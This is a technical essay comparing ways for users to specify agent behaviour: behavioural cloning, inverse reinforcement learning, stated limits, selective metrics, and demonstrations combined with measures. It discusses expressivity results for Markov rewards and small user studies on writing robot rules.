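A rate covers only the events that somebody thought to count. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) treats fixed tests as a way to measure known risks, and also describes monitoring and adversarial audits.

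### Qualities that are easier to show than to measure

One objection is that people cannot put everything they want into a measure. Guan and colleagues give the example of a standard simulated humanoid whose reward combines factors such as speed and control force. It learns to run at the right speed but moves unnaturally. Hardly anyone could write a formula for a natural walk, though most people could demonstrate one. Roy did not present limits as a general replacement for demonstrations. His thesis, *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), also contains work on inverse reinforcement learning and concludes that no universal solution exists.

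One reply is that people who cannot define a quality can often recognise it. Guan and colleagues' method learns a quality from clips that people have ranked, so in principle nobody has to write a formula for it. Their experiments do not show how well this works for a quality that nobody can measure, because even softness of movement had a hand-coded measure.

With language models as graders, users can measure much of what they can describe in words. A decade ago, a program could count the words in an answer but could not tell whether the answer was helpful. These graders are more reliable for some qualities than for others. In *Autorubric*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) had one model grade 100 chatbot conversations on six qualities and compared its grades with reference labels. The model agreed with the labels on factual accuracy in 87% of cases. On satisfaction, helpfulness, naturalness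 and specificity, it chose the same level in only 38% to 58% of cases, but it was within one level in at least 85%.

Grading to within one level may be enough for training, which depends mainly on which responses are better. A grader that is equally generous to every response does no harm. However, the 16 responses to one question are often similar in quality, so an error of one level can reverse their order.

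Some failures are harder to predict. The same grader recognised 70% of the responses that were too short but only 14% of those that were too long, so a rubric criterion such as "not too long" would seem easy to measure but hardly work. The sound of speech is also hard to grade with a rubric. Shan and Shao describe a speech model, Step-Audio-R1.5, whose developers used rubrics for content and staying in character, but pairwise comparisons of responses for tone and naturalness.

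Examples can make a grader more accurate. Rao and Callison-Burch raised a grader's accuracy on students' chemistry answers from 78.0% to 80.7% by showing it five answers that people had marked. A smaller model that other researchers had trained on many marked answers reached 86.8%. Marked answers show how to judge an answer, so the person who supplies them needs to mark well but does not need to be able to write a good answer.

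## The case for combining demonstrations with user-chosen measures

The best rubrics in the medical experiments came from a model that had seen reference answers. The answers were examples of good responses, and the rubrics specified which parts of them earned marks. A user could specify driving in the same way, by recording some nice driving and adding that collisions and lane choice matter but steering jitter does not. The user would not have to write down a target such as being in the right lane 59.8% of the time, because it can be measured from the recordings, and the agent would not try to copy the jitter.

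### Scoring some aspects more than others

In alignment theory, this idea appears in *Selective similarity metrics for imitation* (jessicat, 2016), a short page on the wiki Arbital. A system trained to imitate a human tries to copy every aspect of the human's behaviour, which is inefficient if the user cares about some aspects more than others. A selective similarity metric gives more weight to the aspects the user cares about most.

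The page defines these metrics using proper scoring rules. A scoring rule compares a probability forecast with what happened, and it is proper if reporting the true probabilities gives the best average score. One example is the log-probability, which behavioural cloning maximises.

The sum of two proper scoring rules is also proper. A user can therefore add a second score for what matters, and an exact copy of the demonstrator will still get the best total. The second score only changes which errors lower the total most when the copy is imperfect. In the objection to cloning, one network gained 58 points of log-probability from routine steering, and the other gained 22 from ten safety actions. If the user adds a second score that counts only those ten moments, with double weight, the totals become 58 and 66, so the safer network scores higher.

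The user has to pick these moments by the situation, such as a slow car close ahead, and not by the driver's action. If the driver used the verge in one of ten identical situations and that use were counted five times, the best-scoring policy would use the verge 36% of the time instead of 10%.

A metric can also compare only averages, or moments. In jessicat's simplest case, a system predicts the mean and variance of a number that a human will write down, then draws its own number from the bell curve with that mean and variance. The page describes a form of IRL in the same way. The system predicts a reward function, and a noisy agent pursuing that reward reproduces how often the human moves between states with different features.

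An imitator can go wrong in ways that the metric ignores. Suppose a driver leaves a gap of 10 metres half the time and 50 metres the other half. The mean is 30 metres and the standard deviation is 20. About 7% of a bell curve with that mean and standard deviation lies below zero. An imitator that followed this curve would therefore aim for a negative gap, which means a collision, about one time in 15, even though the driver never left less than 10 metres.

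On the page, jessicat is unsure how safe selective metrics are, and writes that the AI may be acting dangerously where it does not do the task as a human would. The hope is that a crude model of the human will not produce extreme behaviour that satisfies the metric in an unintended way, and jessicat calls for tests in realistic cases. There is a stronger argument that full imitation is safe. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) examine six arguments that an advanced imitator of humans could cause human extinction, and reject all of them. Their reasoning applies less well to a selective imitator, because some of its behaviour need not resemble a human's.

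### Demonstrating what the agent can copy

In a post on Arbital, Christiano interprets Abbeel and Ng's reward as a classifier that distinguishes the human from the agent. He also considers full imitation inefficient, mainly because copying a person is often harder than achieving the goal in some other way. He does not think imitation has to limit an agent to human-level performance, since demonstrators can use AI.

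A selective metric deals with this by relaxing the comparison, whereas Christiano would keep the comparison and change the demonstration. In the game described in Arbital's *Mimicry and meeting halfway*, a human and an AI both attempt a task, and a second AI guesses which attempt was the human's. The human and the first AI each try to pass for the other, but the human must always complete the task.

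The AI can learn only behaviour that it and the human can both perform in ways the evaluator cannot tell apart. If the human can only walk and the AI can only crawl, the AI learns neither. The method is attractive for safety because the human makes every choice about how to achieve the goal, and training never rewards the AI for consequences in the world. But the human has to understand the evaluator well enough to fool it, and may need AI assistance to do so.

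Both proposals are theoretical. The experimental work is narrower, and it gives the user simpler things to say about the demonstrations.

### Saying which direction is better

A user who cannot weigh collisions against speed usually knows that fewer collisions and more speed are better. Syed and Schapire (2007), in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, showed that knowing whether more or less of each measure is better is enough for a learner to outperform its demonstrator. Abbeel and Ng's method cannot do this because it aims to match the demonstrator.

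Suppose the user defines each feature so that more is better. The true weights are still unknown, but none of them is negative, and the method scales them to add up to 1. The learner then looks for the policy π that achieves

v\* = max over π of min over w of w · (μ(π) − μ_E)

where μ_E is the demonstrator's feature expectations. This is a game in which the learner picks a policy and an opponent picks the weights that make it look worst beside the demonstrator. The opponent can put all the weight on one feature, so the learner has to maximise its smallest lead.

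For example, suppose policy A leads the demonstrator by 0.06 on safety and 0.10 on speed, and policy B leads by 0.02 and 0.40. The method picks A because A's smallest lead, 0.06, is larger than B's, 0.02. B would be better for any user who gave safety less than 88% of the weight and speed the rest, so the method is very cautious.

The value v\* is never negative. Von Neumann proved that the result of such a game is the same whichever player goes first. If the opponent chooses the weights first, the learner can respond with the best policy for those weights, which does at least as well as the demonstrator.

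The algorithm starts with equal weights and finds the best policy for them. It then reduces each feature's weight, with the largest cuts where the learner most outperforms the demonstrator, and repeats. At the end it picks one of the policies it has found at random. The number of rounds it needs grows with the logarithm of the number of features, much more slowly than the limit on rounds for Abbeel and Ng's method.

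Syed and Schapire tested both methods in a driving simulator much like Abbeel and Ng's, where the three features were speed, avoiding collisions and staying on the road. One demonstrator drove as fast as possible and did not care about collisions. The other drove slowly and tried to hit cars and leave the road.

| Driver | Speed | Collisions per second | Off-roads per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast demonstrator | Fast | 1.1 | 0 |
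| Abbeel and Ng's method | Fast | 1.1 | 0 |
| Syed and Schapire's method | Fast | 0.5 | 0 |
| Bad demonstrator | Slow | 2.23 | 8.0 |
| Abbeel and Ng's method | Slow | 2.23 | 8.0 |
| Syed and Schapire's method | Medium | 0 | 0 |
| Syed and Schapire's method with no demonstrator | Medium | 0 | 0 |

Given three directions, the learner drove safely even though the demonstrator drove terribly. The last row shows the same result with no demonstration, so the recordings added nothing in this case. They did have an effect with the fast demonstrator, but one that many users would not like. The learner is not allowed to do worse than the demonstrator on any feature, and the demonstrator was already driving at top speed, so the learner could not slow down to avoid the remaining collisions.

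The user may not know whether more of a feature, such as time in the right lane, is good or bad. Syed and Schapire recommend including such a feature twice, once with its sign reversed. Any lead over the demonstrator on one copy is then an equal deficit on the other, so the smallest lead across all features cannot be more than zero, and the method no longer guarantees an improvement. If every feature appears twice, the method imitates the demonstrator, as Abbeel and Ng's does.

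### Doing at least as well as each demonstration

Syed and Schapire compare averages, and an average can be good while many individual runs are poor. Shah, Agadakos and colleagues (2025), in *Imitation Learning via Focused Satisficing*, compare the learner with one demonstration at a time. They start from the theory that people facing a hard task settle for acceptable behaviour rather than seek the best. A novice who lands a simulated spacecraft slowly and jerkily may be content with the landing. The acceptable standard is unknown and can vary between demonstrations, but a run that is at least as good as the demonstration in every respect the person cares about should meet it.

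The user lists cost features, which are quantities where less is better. For the spacecraft, these include its distance from the landing pad and its rate of spin. The learner then minimises its "subdominance", which for a run ξ and a demonstration d is

Σₖ max(0, αₖ · (fₖ(ξ) − fₖ(d)) + 1)

Here fₖ is the total of cost k over the run, and αₖ sets the margin by which the learner should beat the demonstration. With αₖ = 10, the margin is 0.1. Suppose the demonstration has an offset of 0.4 and a spin of 0.30, and the learner has 0.2 and 0.35. The offset contributes nothing, because the learner beats the demonstration by more than the margin. The spin contributes 10 × 0.05 + 1 = 1.5. An even more accurate landing would not make up for this, as it could in a weighted sum, so the learner has to reduce its spin.

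A poor demonstration is easy to beat on every measure, so it soon stops affecting training, which then concentrates on the good ones. A variant compares short stretches of a run, so the learner can use a good stretch from a demonstration that was poor overall.

Shah and colleagues tested the method on five simulated tasks, with 100 demonstrations of each from a deliberately mediocre policy. They also collected demonstrations of the landing task from people who were not experts. The table gives average scores on each task's own reward, which the learners did not see:

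| Task | Demonstrations | Behavioural cloning | Subdominance, listed costs | Subdominance, learned costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole | 116 | 70 | 198 | 200 |
| Landing | 113 | 164 | 268 | −269 |
| Hopper | 858 | 671 | 1,470 | 1,373 |
| Half-cheetah | 686 | 1,283 | 1,591 | 1,463 |
| Walker | 891 | 526 | 1,688 | 2,592 |
| Landing, human demonstrations | 173 | −75 | 193 | −487 |

With the listed costs, the learner beat both the average demonstration and the clone every time. It beat the human demonstrators by a small margin, but every other method in that test scored well below the demonstrators.

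The pole task shows why it helps to compare each measure separately. T-REX, a method that infers a single reward from ranked demonstrations, kept the pole up almost perfectly, scoring 199 out of 200. But it moved the cart from side to side far more than the demonstrators had, so its runs rarely matched or beat a demonstration on every measure.

Beating every demonstration may be impossible when the demonstrations have different strengths. If one driver is fast and another is smooth, the learner has to be faster than the first and smoother than the second. *Imitation Beyond Expectation Using Pluralistic Stochastic Dominance* (Farajzadeh, Saeed and colleagues, 2025), a later paper by some of the same researchers, addresses this by using optimal transport, the mathematics behind the Wasserstein distance, to pair the learner's runs with demonstrations. Different runs can then be compared with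 different demonstrators.

### Labelling the style with a program

When demonstrations show different kinds of behaviour, the user may want to choose among them. *Learning Calibratable Policies using Programmatic Style-Consistency* (Zhan, Tseng and colleagues, 2020) lets the user do this by writing labelling functions, which are short programs that read a trajectory and return a label. For example, one function returns 1 if a basketball player ends up more than a set distance from the starting point, and 0 otherwise. In the terms used for behaviour measures, the program is the embedding, the cost is 0 for a match and 1 for a mismatch, and the reference is the label the user asks for. The demonstrations determine all the behaviour that the label does not specify.

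The simplest way to use the labels is to run the program on every recording and give the clone the label as an extra input. Zhan and colleagues found this unreliable, because the clone can learn what usually accompanies a label without producing the labelled event. A player might turn towards the basket, for example, and never score. They therefore added a second loss:

1. Pick a label and let the policy act with that label as input.
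2. Run the labelling function on the result.
3. Penalise the policy if the two labels differ.

A program that returns a category gives no gradient to train on, so they trained one network to imitate the program and another to predict how the environment responds to each action. They then used gradients through both networks to adjust the policy's actions towards the right label.

Programs sorted professional basketball players' movements into three levels each of speed, displacement, destination, direction and curvature. The policy produced the requested level in 95% to 97% of runs for four of these measures and in 81% for curvature. The clone that only received the label did so in 61% to 83%. When all five measures were requested together with four levels each, giving 1,024 combinations, the policy got all five right in 55% of runs and the clone in 21%.

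The extra control made the imitation slightly less accurate. The policy gave the players' recorded actions about 10% less probability density per step than the clone did, which Zhan and colleagues regard as no real loss. On a simulated running robot the drop was about 27%, though further training reduced it. Control was also weaker on the robot, at 77% to 80% for single labels.

This approach suits qualities that are easier to show than to measure. For the simulated humanoid that runs unnaturally, a program could set the speed and recordings of people could supply the gait. The policy can still only produce styles that the recordings contain, and neither of the two losses trains it to do the task well. *Offline Reinforcement Learning of High-Quality Behaviors Under Robust Style Alignment* (2026) keeps the labelling functions and adds a task reward, so the agent can learn to perform better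 within the requested style.

### Saying what to ignore

Some users would find even a short program too hard to write, but they can say "stay away from the laptop". *Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025) uses such sentences to reduce the ambiguity of inverse reinforcement learning. In the paper, a robot arm carries a mug across a table that has a laptop on it and a person nearby. If a demonstrated path curves away from the laptop and towards the person, the user may want the arm to avoid the laptop, to move closer to the person, or both.

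The state consists of 19 numbers for the positions and rotations involved. A language model reads the instruction and marks each number as relevant or irrelevant, which gives a mask m with a 1 for each relevant number and a 0 for each irrelevant one. Training then minimises

L_IRL + λ · Σⱼ (1 − mⱼ) · |r(s with number j disturbed) − r(s)|

summed over the demonstrated states. The first term is the usual maximum entropy loss. The second disturbs each irrelevant number at random and penalises any change in the reward. If the person's position is irrelevant and disturbing it moves the reward from 0.8 to 0.5, the penalty grows by 0.3λ. The learned reward therefore comes to depend mostly on the arm and the laptop.

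Instructions can also be ambiguous, and a demonstration helps to interpret them. If the user says only "stay away", a language model compares the demonstrated path with the shortest one to infer what the user was avoiding. The model recovered the intended instruction 76% of the time.

Hwang and colleagues scored each learned reward by how often it ranked the better of two paths higher. The usual approach, in which the reward network only receives the sentence as an input, needed up to 4.7 times as many demonstrations to do as well as their method. Both methods had the same sentences, so the gain comes from using the sentence to rule out explanations of the demonstrations.

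### When one of the inputs is wrong

A sceptic could reply that using both inputs brings in the faults of each. The demonstrator may drive badly, the user may choose the wrong features, and a program or language model may misinterpret what the user meant. The inputs can also interfere with each other. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), people who focused a demonstration on the one feature a robot had misunderstood were less consistent about the other features.

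The results support this only in part, because a fault in the demonstrations survives if it scores well on one of the user's features. Syed and Schapire's learner avoided the bad demonstrator's faults completely, because the user's directions ruled them out. It kept some of the fast demonstrator's collisions, because matching that demonstrator's top speed conflicted with safety.

Errors in the user's part did limited damage when the demonstrations could outweigh them. Zhan and colleagues added noise to their labelling functions and found that a given percentage of wrong labels lowered the policy's accuracy by a smaller percentage. In the robot experiments, masks produced from clear instructions kept every relevant number, but about a fifth of what they kept was irrelevant. When the instruction was vague and the language model had to clarify it first, the masks also left out 12% of the relevant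 numbers.

The penalty in *Masked IRL* tolerates such mistakes because the reward can still depend on a wrongly masked number if the demonstrations support this strongly enough. Hwang and colleagues also tried setting the masked numbers to zero. That worked with correct masks but poorly with the language model's, especially as demonstrations were added, because more data cannot restore a number the network never receives. On a real robot, they measured how far the path chosen by the learned reward fell short of the best available path. Correct masks reduced this shortfall by 59% and the language model's masks by 45%, so the mask errors removed about a quarter of the benefit.

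Omissions are harder to assess, because most of these tests use the same features for training and scoring. Zhan and colleagues measured style with the same labelling functions they used in training, and the simulated users of Hwang and colleagues had preferences over only five features, all of which the instructions could name. A policy could have neglected something else without lowering its score.

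Shah and colleagues did have a separate measure, the task's own reward, which sometimes conflicted with the listed costs. They calculated how often a run was at least as good as a demonstration on every cost, then divided that by the rate for a randomly chosen demonstration. On the walking task, the plain clone did best, at 8.7 times the demonstrations' rate, but it earned much less reward than the demonstrations. On the landing task, the version with learned costs did best, at 2.2 times, and had an average reward of −269. Its three cost features came from a network trained on demonstrations marked acceptable or unacceptable, so nobody had chosen the features directly.

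An appendix explains how a failed run can have a low total cost. Suppose every step costs 10 until the agent succeeds. A demonstration that succeeds after four steps costs 40, and a slower success after six costs 60. A run that crashes after three steps costs only 30, so it ranks above both the demonstration and the slower landing, and the learner is pushed towards crashing early. Shah and colleagues correct this by adding a fixed cost for each step that a short run leaves out. The demonstration shows a success, but the comparison uses only total costs, so somebody has to notice the early crashes and change the measure.

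## Which kinds of instruction each route can express

Syed and Schapire's method is a game between a learner and an opponent. *Of Moments and Matching* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) describes a large family of imitation methods, including behavioural cloning, as games of this kind. On this view, the routes are one calculation with different inputs, and what a user can express depends on what the opponent is allowed to measure.

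### One game with different critics

The learner picks a policy π. A critic then picks a function f that scores each situation and action, looking for the one on which the learner and the demonstrator differ most:

min over π of max over f of E_π[Σₜ f(sₜ, aₜ)] − E_demonstrator[Σₜ f(sₜ, aₜ)]

The average total of such a function is a moment, so matching these averages is moment matching. Feature expectations are moments, with one function per feature. If the critic's functions include the demonstrator's true reward, and every function has the same average total for the learner as for the demonstrator, then the learner gets as much reward on average as the demonstrator. Abbeel and Ng used this argument for weighted sums of features, but it works for any class of functions.

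Abbeel and Ng's method, maximum entropy IRL and Ho and Ermon's adversarial method all run the learner and compare what happens to it with what happened to the demonstrator. Cloning never runs the learner, and its critic instead compares the learner's choice in each of the demonstrator's recorded situations with the recorded action. This comparison leaves out where an action leads, so the critic's functions have to stand for the action's long-run value. DAgger's critic also compares actions, but in situations the learner has reached. The Wasserstein distance also fits this pattern, with its test function as the critic.

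Suppose a drive lasts 100 steps and begins at a junction where a wrong turning leads to a road with no way back. The learner takes the wrong turning in 10% of drives and otherwise copies the demonstrator perfectly. In the situations the demonstrator encountered, the learner has a 10% chance of an error at one step out of 100, so its average error is 0.001 per step. In its own drives, it spends about 10% of its time on the wrong road, so its error is about 100 times larger when a critic evaluates it on those drives.

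Swamy and colleagues prove that this gap is general. Suppose the critic can find an average difference of at most ε over T steps. The learner's loss is then at most proportional to εT if the critic is applied to the learner's drives, but can reach εT² if it is applied only to the demonstrator's situations. For DAgger, the bound is εHT, where H is roughly the number of steps the demonstrator needs to recover from a mistake. When recovery is impossible, as on the wrong road, H is as large as T and DAgger's guarantee is no better than cloning's.

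The better guarantee comes with a harder search. If each of 20 steps offers five actions and every choice leads somewhere new, a learner that has to match whole drives has 5²⁰ possible drives to consider, about 95 trillion, while one that matches actions one situation at a time has only 100 options to consider, five at each step.

The choice of functions matters as much as the choice of situations. Swamy and colleagues simulated a drone whose demonstrator avoided trees by swerving in various directions. A learner that matched the average action flew straight into a tree, and DAgger's corrections didn't help because they also averaged out. The drone got through the forest once the critic's functions rewarded swerving regardless of direction. Somebody had to know that the direction didn't matter, and defining a behaviour measure requires the same knowledge.

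A behaviour embedding can summarise a whole drive, whereas all these critics except the Wasserstein test function score one step at a time and add up the scores. This is a difference between routes that have so far looked like the same calculation.

### A share of time as the target

A user can ask for something that one fixed reward does not express, even if the request depends only on how often the agent takes each action in each situation. These frequencies are called the policy's occupancy measure. Ordinary reinforcement learning multiplies each frequency by a reward and adds up the results, so its objective is a linear function of the occupancy measure. *Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs* (Zahavy, Desjardins and colleagues, 2021) allows any convex function instead, meaning one whose value midway between two points is never above the average of its values at those points. Two examples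 are the distance from the demonstrator's occupancy measure and a penalty for missing a target share of time in a given situation.

Suppose the road is empty and the user wants the car in the right lane 40% of the time. If x is its share of time there, the objective is to minimise (x − 0.4)². A fixed reward of w for each step in the right lane averages w · x per step. The best x is 1 if w is positive and 0 if w is negative, and every x is equally good if w is zero. No value of w makes 40% the only best choice, because every fixed reward has at least one optimal policy that never randomises, while a convex objective may require a mixture.

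Zahavy and colleagues get round this by changing the reward after every round. A second player sets it from the slope of the objective at the average so far, which here gives a reward of 2 · (0.4 − average) for each step in the right lane. If the first policy always uses that lane, training goes like this:

| Round | Reward for the right lane | Best policy | Average share after the round |
|---|---|---|---|
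| 1 | (starting policy) | Always use it | 1.00 |
| 2 | −1.20 | Never use it | 0.50 |
| 3 | −0.20 | Never use it | 0.33 |
| 4 | +0.13 | Always use it | 0.50 |
| 5 | −0.20 | Never use it | 0.40 |

An agent that picks one of the five policies at random before each drive spends 40% of its time in the right lane on average. Zahavy and colleagues prove that, for any convex objective, averaging policies this way approaches the best achievable result. They also show that Abbeel and Ng's loop is a case of this procedure in which the objective is distance from the demonstrator.

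IRL can therefore match a demonstrator who spends 40% of the time in the right lane, as long as the user keeps the whole list of policies. If the user keeps only the last reward and trains a new agent on it, the car never uses the right lane.

In real traffic, a fixed reward could reach 40% by rewarding use of the right lane in some conditions and penalising it in others, but its designer would first have to work out how often each condition arises.

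### Tasks that no single reward captures

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) distinguish the task a person has in mind from the reward used to convey it. They consider three kinds of task: a set of acceptable policies, an ordering of policies from better to worse, and an ordering of trajectories. An ordering of trajectories can express preferences such as reaching the goal safely within thirty steps or, failing that, a subgoal within twenty. For each kind, they prove that some tasks cannot be expressed by any Markov reward, which is a reward that depends only on the present step and not on what came before.

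One of their examples is an agent on a grid that should always move in the same direction, whichever direction that is. A smaller version shows why this fails. A car passes two obstacles and returns to the middle of the road in between, so its situation at the second obstacle shows nothing about how it passed the first. The user wants it to pass both on the same side. Let r₁ and r₂ be the rewards at the two obstacles for passing on the left (L) or the right (R). Then

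[r₁(L) + r₂(L)] + [r₁(R) + r₂(R)] = [r₁(L) + r₂(R)] + [r₁(R) + r₂(L)]

The left-hand side adds the total rewards of the two steady drives, and the right-hand side adds those of the two drives that switch sides. Both sums contain the same four rewards, so the steady drives can't both have higher totals than both of the drives that switch.

Skalse and Abate (2024) explain the grid example in a similar way in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*. If "always north" and "always east" are both optimal, then both moves are optimal in every square, so any zigzag that combines them is optimal too. The same reasoning shows that no reward can make playing rock, paper and scissors with equal probability the only optimal policy. If the equal mix is optimal, each of the three moves must be optimal too, so always playing rock does just as well.

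Demonstrations solve one of these problems but not the other. A clone of someone who plays the three moves equally often learns to do the same. But suppose half the drivers in the recordings pass both obstacles on the left and half pass both on the right. A clone that sees only its present situation learns to choose each side half the time at each obstacle, so half its drives switch sides. Matching occupancy measures doesn't help, because this clone takes every action in every situation exactly as often as the drivers did. (An occupancy measure identifies a policy only among policies without memory, and a driver who repeats an earlier choice is using memory.)

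A behaviour measure can express the request directly. The embedding counts how often the car switches sides, and the target is zero. Both steady drives are then at distance 0 from the target, and both switching drives are at distance 1.

Tasks that no reward can express may be uncommon in practice. Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies in tiny environments, typically with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of the sets had no suitable reward, and the share without one grew as the acceptable policies became less alike. But users don't choose acceptable policies at random. If a user would be happy with one particular policy that never randomises, a reward of 0 for the action that policy would take and −1 for any other will always express it. For example, a user who would settle for "always pass on the left" can specify it with a reward and doesn't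 need a behaviour measure.

Skalse and Abate consider this test too weak, because training rarely finds the best policy in a complex environment. A useful reward must also correctly rank the imperfect policies that training does find. For several reasonable objectives, no reward meets this stricter requirement. Skalse and Abate prove that a single reward can replace several only if the user's objective amounts to a weighted sum of them. Syed and Schapire's objective, the smallest lead over the demonstrator, is generally not a weighted sum.

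Markov rewards also fail to express caution about risk. A user might prefer a policy that reliably earns 5 to one that earns 11 half the time and otherwise nothing, even though the gamble averages 5.5. If the discount factor is at least 0.5, any Markov reward that ranks all conceivable trajectories in the same order as the original reward is a rescaled and shifted version of it, so it still favours the gamble. A behaviour measure that summarises each run by its total and sets 5 as the target favours the reliable policy, which is at distance 0. The gamble is at distance 5.5, the average of its two possible misses, 6 and 5.

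### Orderings over policies

*On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams et al., 2023) compares 17 ways of stating an objective. One method ranks at least as high as another if, in every environment, it can express every ordering of policies that the other can. Specifying an ordering of policies directly ranks highest by definition, because the paper treats a task as such an ordering. Markov rewards rank several levels lower.

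A behaviour measure with a reference also orders policies by their distance from the reference, which it computes from the probabilities a policy gives to its possible trajectories. Subramani and colleagues rank arbitrary functions of these probabilities near the top in expressiveness, above any method that averages scores from individual runs. For example, a user may want a car to take the scenic route on at least half its drives and have no preference beyond that. Averaging can't express this, because if scenic drives score higher, a larger share of them always raises the average.

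Only some behaviour measures have this extra power. When the target is a single summary, the Wasserstein distance reduces to an average over drives, so the measure belongs with the methods that score each run separately. To have the extra power, a measure must use a spread of behaviour as its reference, such as a fleet in which 40% of the cars keep right, or depend on the whole distribution in some other way.

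A distance cannot express every ordering of policies. A user might insist that even the smallest reduction in collisions outranks any improvement in lane choice. Subramani and colleagues point out that no function that gives each policy a single number can represent some priorities of this kind. A distance is such a function, so for those priorities the user would have to compare policies on collisions first and on lane choice only to break ties.

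Measures based on trajectories also can't distinguish policies that differ only in situations those policies never reach. For example, a user may care what the car would do if a child ran into the road, even though no child does so in training. The user can distinguish such policies by including that situation among Pacchiano and colleagues' probe states.

Skalse and Abate identify a further kind of instruction, which concerns what the agent could do. For example, an instruction might require that the agent always be *able* to return to its starting point, whether or not it does. In a single known environment, someone can list the places from which the agent couldn't return and write a reward that penalises them, but no single reward works in every environment, except in trivial cases. A trajectory embedding has much the same difficulty because a recording of the car's path doesn't show where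 else it could have gone.

### Adding memory or more rewards

A defender of rewards can reply that most of these failures come from one narrow format. In the obstacle example, suppose the car's situation includes one extra bit of memory that records the side on which it passed the first obstacle. A reward of 1 for passing the second obstacle on the same side then expresses the task exactly.

Reward machines generalise this trick. A reward machine has a finite number of internal states, moves between them as events occur, and applies a different reward in each. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) explains that the memory these states provide turns a history-dependent reward into a Markov one, so standard training algorithms work. Standard reward machines cannot handle tasks that require open-ended counting, but *Expressive Reward Synthesis with the Runtime Monitoring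 Language* (2025) describes an extension that can.

Several reward functions together can also express tasks that a single one cannot. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (Miura, 2023) considers an agent that should take a certain action in exactly one of two situations. This is the obstacle task with the sides relabelled at the second obstacle. Each use of the action earns 1 on the first reward and −1 on the second, and the totals must be at least 2 and −8 respectively. If the agent alternates between the two situations forever with a discount factor of 0.9, using the action in only one of them gives totals of about 5 and −5, which meet both minimums. Using it in neither gives 0 on the first reward, which is too low, and using it in both gives −10 on the second, which is also too low.

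Miura proves that such minimums can separate any acceptable policies from any unacceptable ones if none of them randomises and no acceptable policy has the same occupancy measure as an unacceptable one. The proof may use as many rewards as there are unacceptable policies. Randomised policies can still meet the minimums without following the instruction. For example, an agent that tosses a coin in each situation also has a total of 5, so it passes both limits but ignores the instruction half the time. Memory works better for the obstacle task.

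In rock, paper, scissors, a bonus for randomness makes choosing each move with equal probability the only optimal policy when all three moves earn the same reward. Maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) already includes such a bonus, so the reward it infers can describe mixtures of actions that the same reward could not describe without the bonus.

These replies recover much of what a behaviour measure can express, but mostly for a person who already knows what is missing. Someone has to decide that the car should store the side of the first obstacle, which resembles choosing a summary. Subramani and colleagues note that many methods for learning rewards assume a Markov reward. If the demonstrator's aim depends on history, such a method still returns a reward that does not capture that aim.

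An agent may be unable to learn a task even when a method can express it. Subramani and colleagues suspect that the most expressive methods in their comparison are intractable in general. One of them combines many separate rewards, and to express everything it can, it needs one for each combination of state, action and next state. A world with 100 states and five actions would need 50,000 rewards.

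Zahavy and colleagues' guarantee covers only convex objectives, and the number of side switches is not convex. Both steady drives score 0, so a convex function would be at most 0 for the policy whose occupancy measure is midway between theirs. That policy is the coin-tosser, which averages 0.5 switches. Objectives that push an agent away from a reference can also be non-convex. For non-convex objectives, the method gives only upper and lower bounds on the best achievable value.

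Even where guarantees exist, they can be weak. *Provably Efficient Concave Utility Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026) describes a method for objectives with limits that needs samples in proportion to roughly 1/ε⁶ to get within ε of the best result. Halving the permitted error takes about 64 times as many samples in the worst case. Pacchiano and colleagues trained simulated robots on whole-run summaries anyway, so a missing or weak guarantee doesn't mean that training will fail. But giving the car one extra bit of memory makes its task an ordinary reinforcement learning problem, and a user who can find such a reformulation has good reason to prefer it.

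## What each route asks of the user, and who picks the features

A format is of little use to someone who cannot fill it in, even if it can express what they want. A taxi passenger may know exactly how a lane change should feel but be unable to drive the car, write an embedding or say how often sharp steering is acceptable.

The table compares what each route requires of the user. "Decisions" are the choices a user makes before or after training, excluding the thousands of small ones made while driving a demonstration.

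| Route | Skill needed | Features to name | Simulator or trial runs | Decisions | If the user leaves something out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | Doing the task | None | Not for training | One: which recordings to use | The agent copies whatever the demonstrator happened to do |
| IRL | Doing the task | A list of candidates (15 on the highway), unless a network learns the reward | Yes | One per feature, and sometimes which policy to keep | The reward cannot depend on an unlisted feature, and may misjudge one shown carelessly |
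| Distance to a reference | Describing behaviour and supplying a reference | Those in the summary | Usually | Four: summary, cost, reference and strength | Policies that differ only in that respect count as identical |
| Stated limits | Detecting events and knowing which rates are achievable | One event per limit | Yes | Two per limit, plus a task reward | The agent does it as often as the task reward makes worthwhile |
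| Demonstrations plus a stated measure | Doing the task and saying what matters | Those to match, improve or ignore | Usually | From one sentence to one choice per feature | The demonstrations fill the gap in some methods only |

Researchers have often done the user's job themselves. Abbeel and Ng, for example, chose the fifteen highway features and did the driving. Studies with outside participants are small and mostly about robots, but they give some idea of which parts of that job people do well.

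### Writing rules and weights

In *Improving user specifications for robot behavior through active preference learning*, Wilde, Blidaru and colleagues (2020) asked 31 people, mostly from an engineering faculty, to set traffic rules for a simulated robot that carries material around a factory. Participants drew roads, areas to avoid and reduced-speed zones on a map. Each person drew between 10 and 38 rules, 21 on average. When the robot obeyed every rule, its journeys took 1.81 times as long as with no rules.

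Participants then chose between two routes up to 20 times, seeing each route's duration and the rules it broke. All but one accepted at least one alternative to the route their rules had produced. The software used these choices to estimate how much delay each person would accept to keep each rule they had drawn. The revised rules cut the average journey time by 14%, to 1.55 times the unrestricted time. People who had drawn more rules tended to accept more alternatives.

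Wilde and colleagues conclude that people had not foreseen how much time their rules would add to the routes. That is plausible, since almost half wanted to edit their rules once they saw the routes, although displaying the durations may also have encouraged people to care about speed. The participants could say which parts of the factory mattered to them, but had more trouble saying how much each rule mattered, which Abbeel and Ng also could not state for driving. Choices are an imperfect source of weights too, since for four participants no fixed set of weights could explain all their choices.

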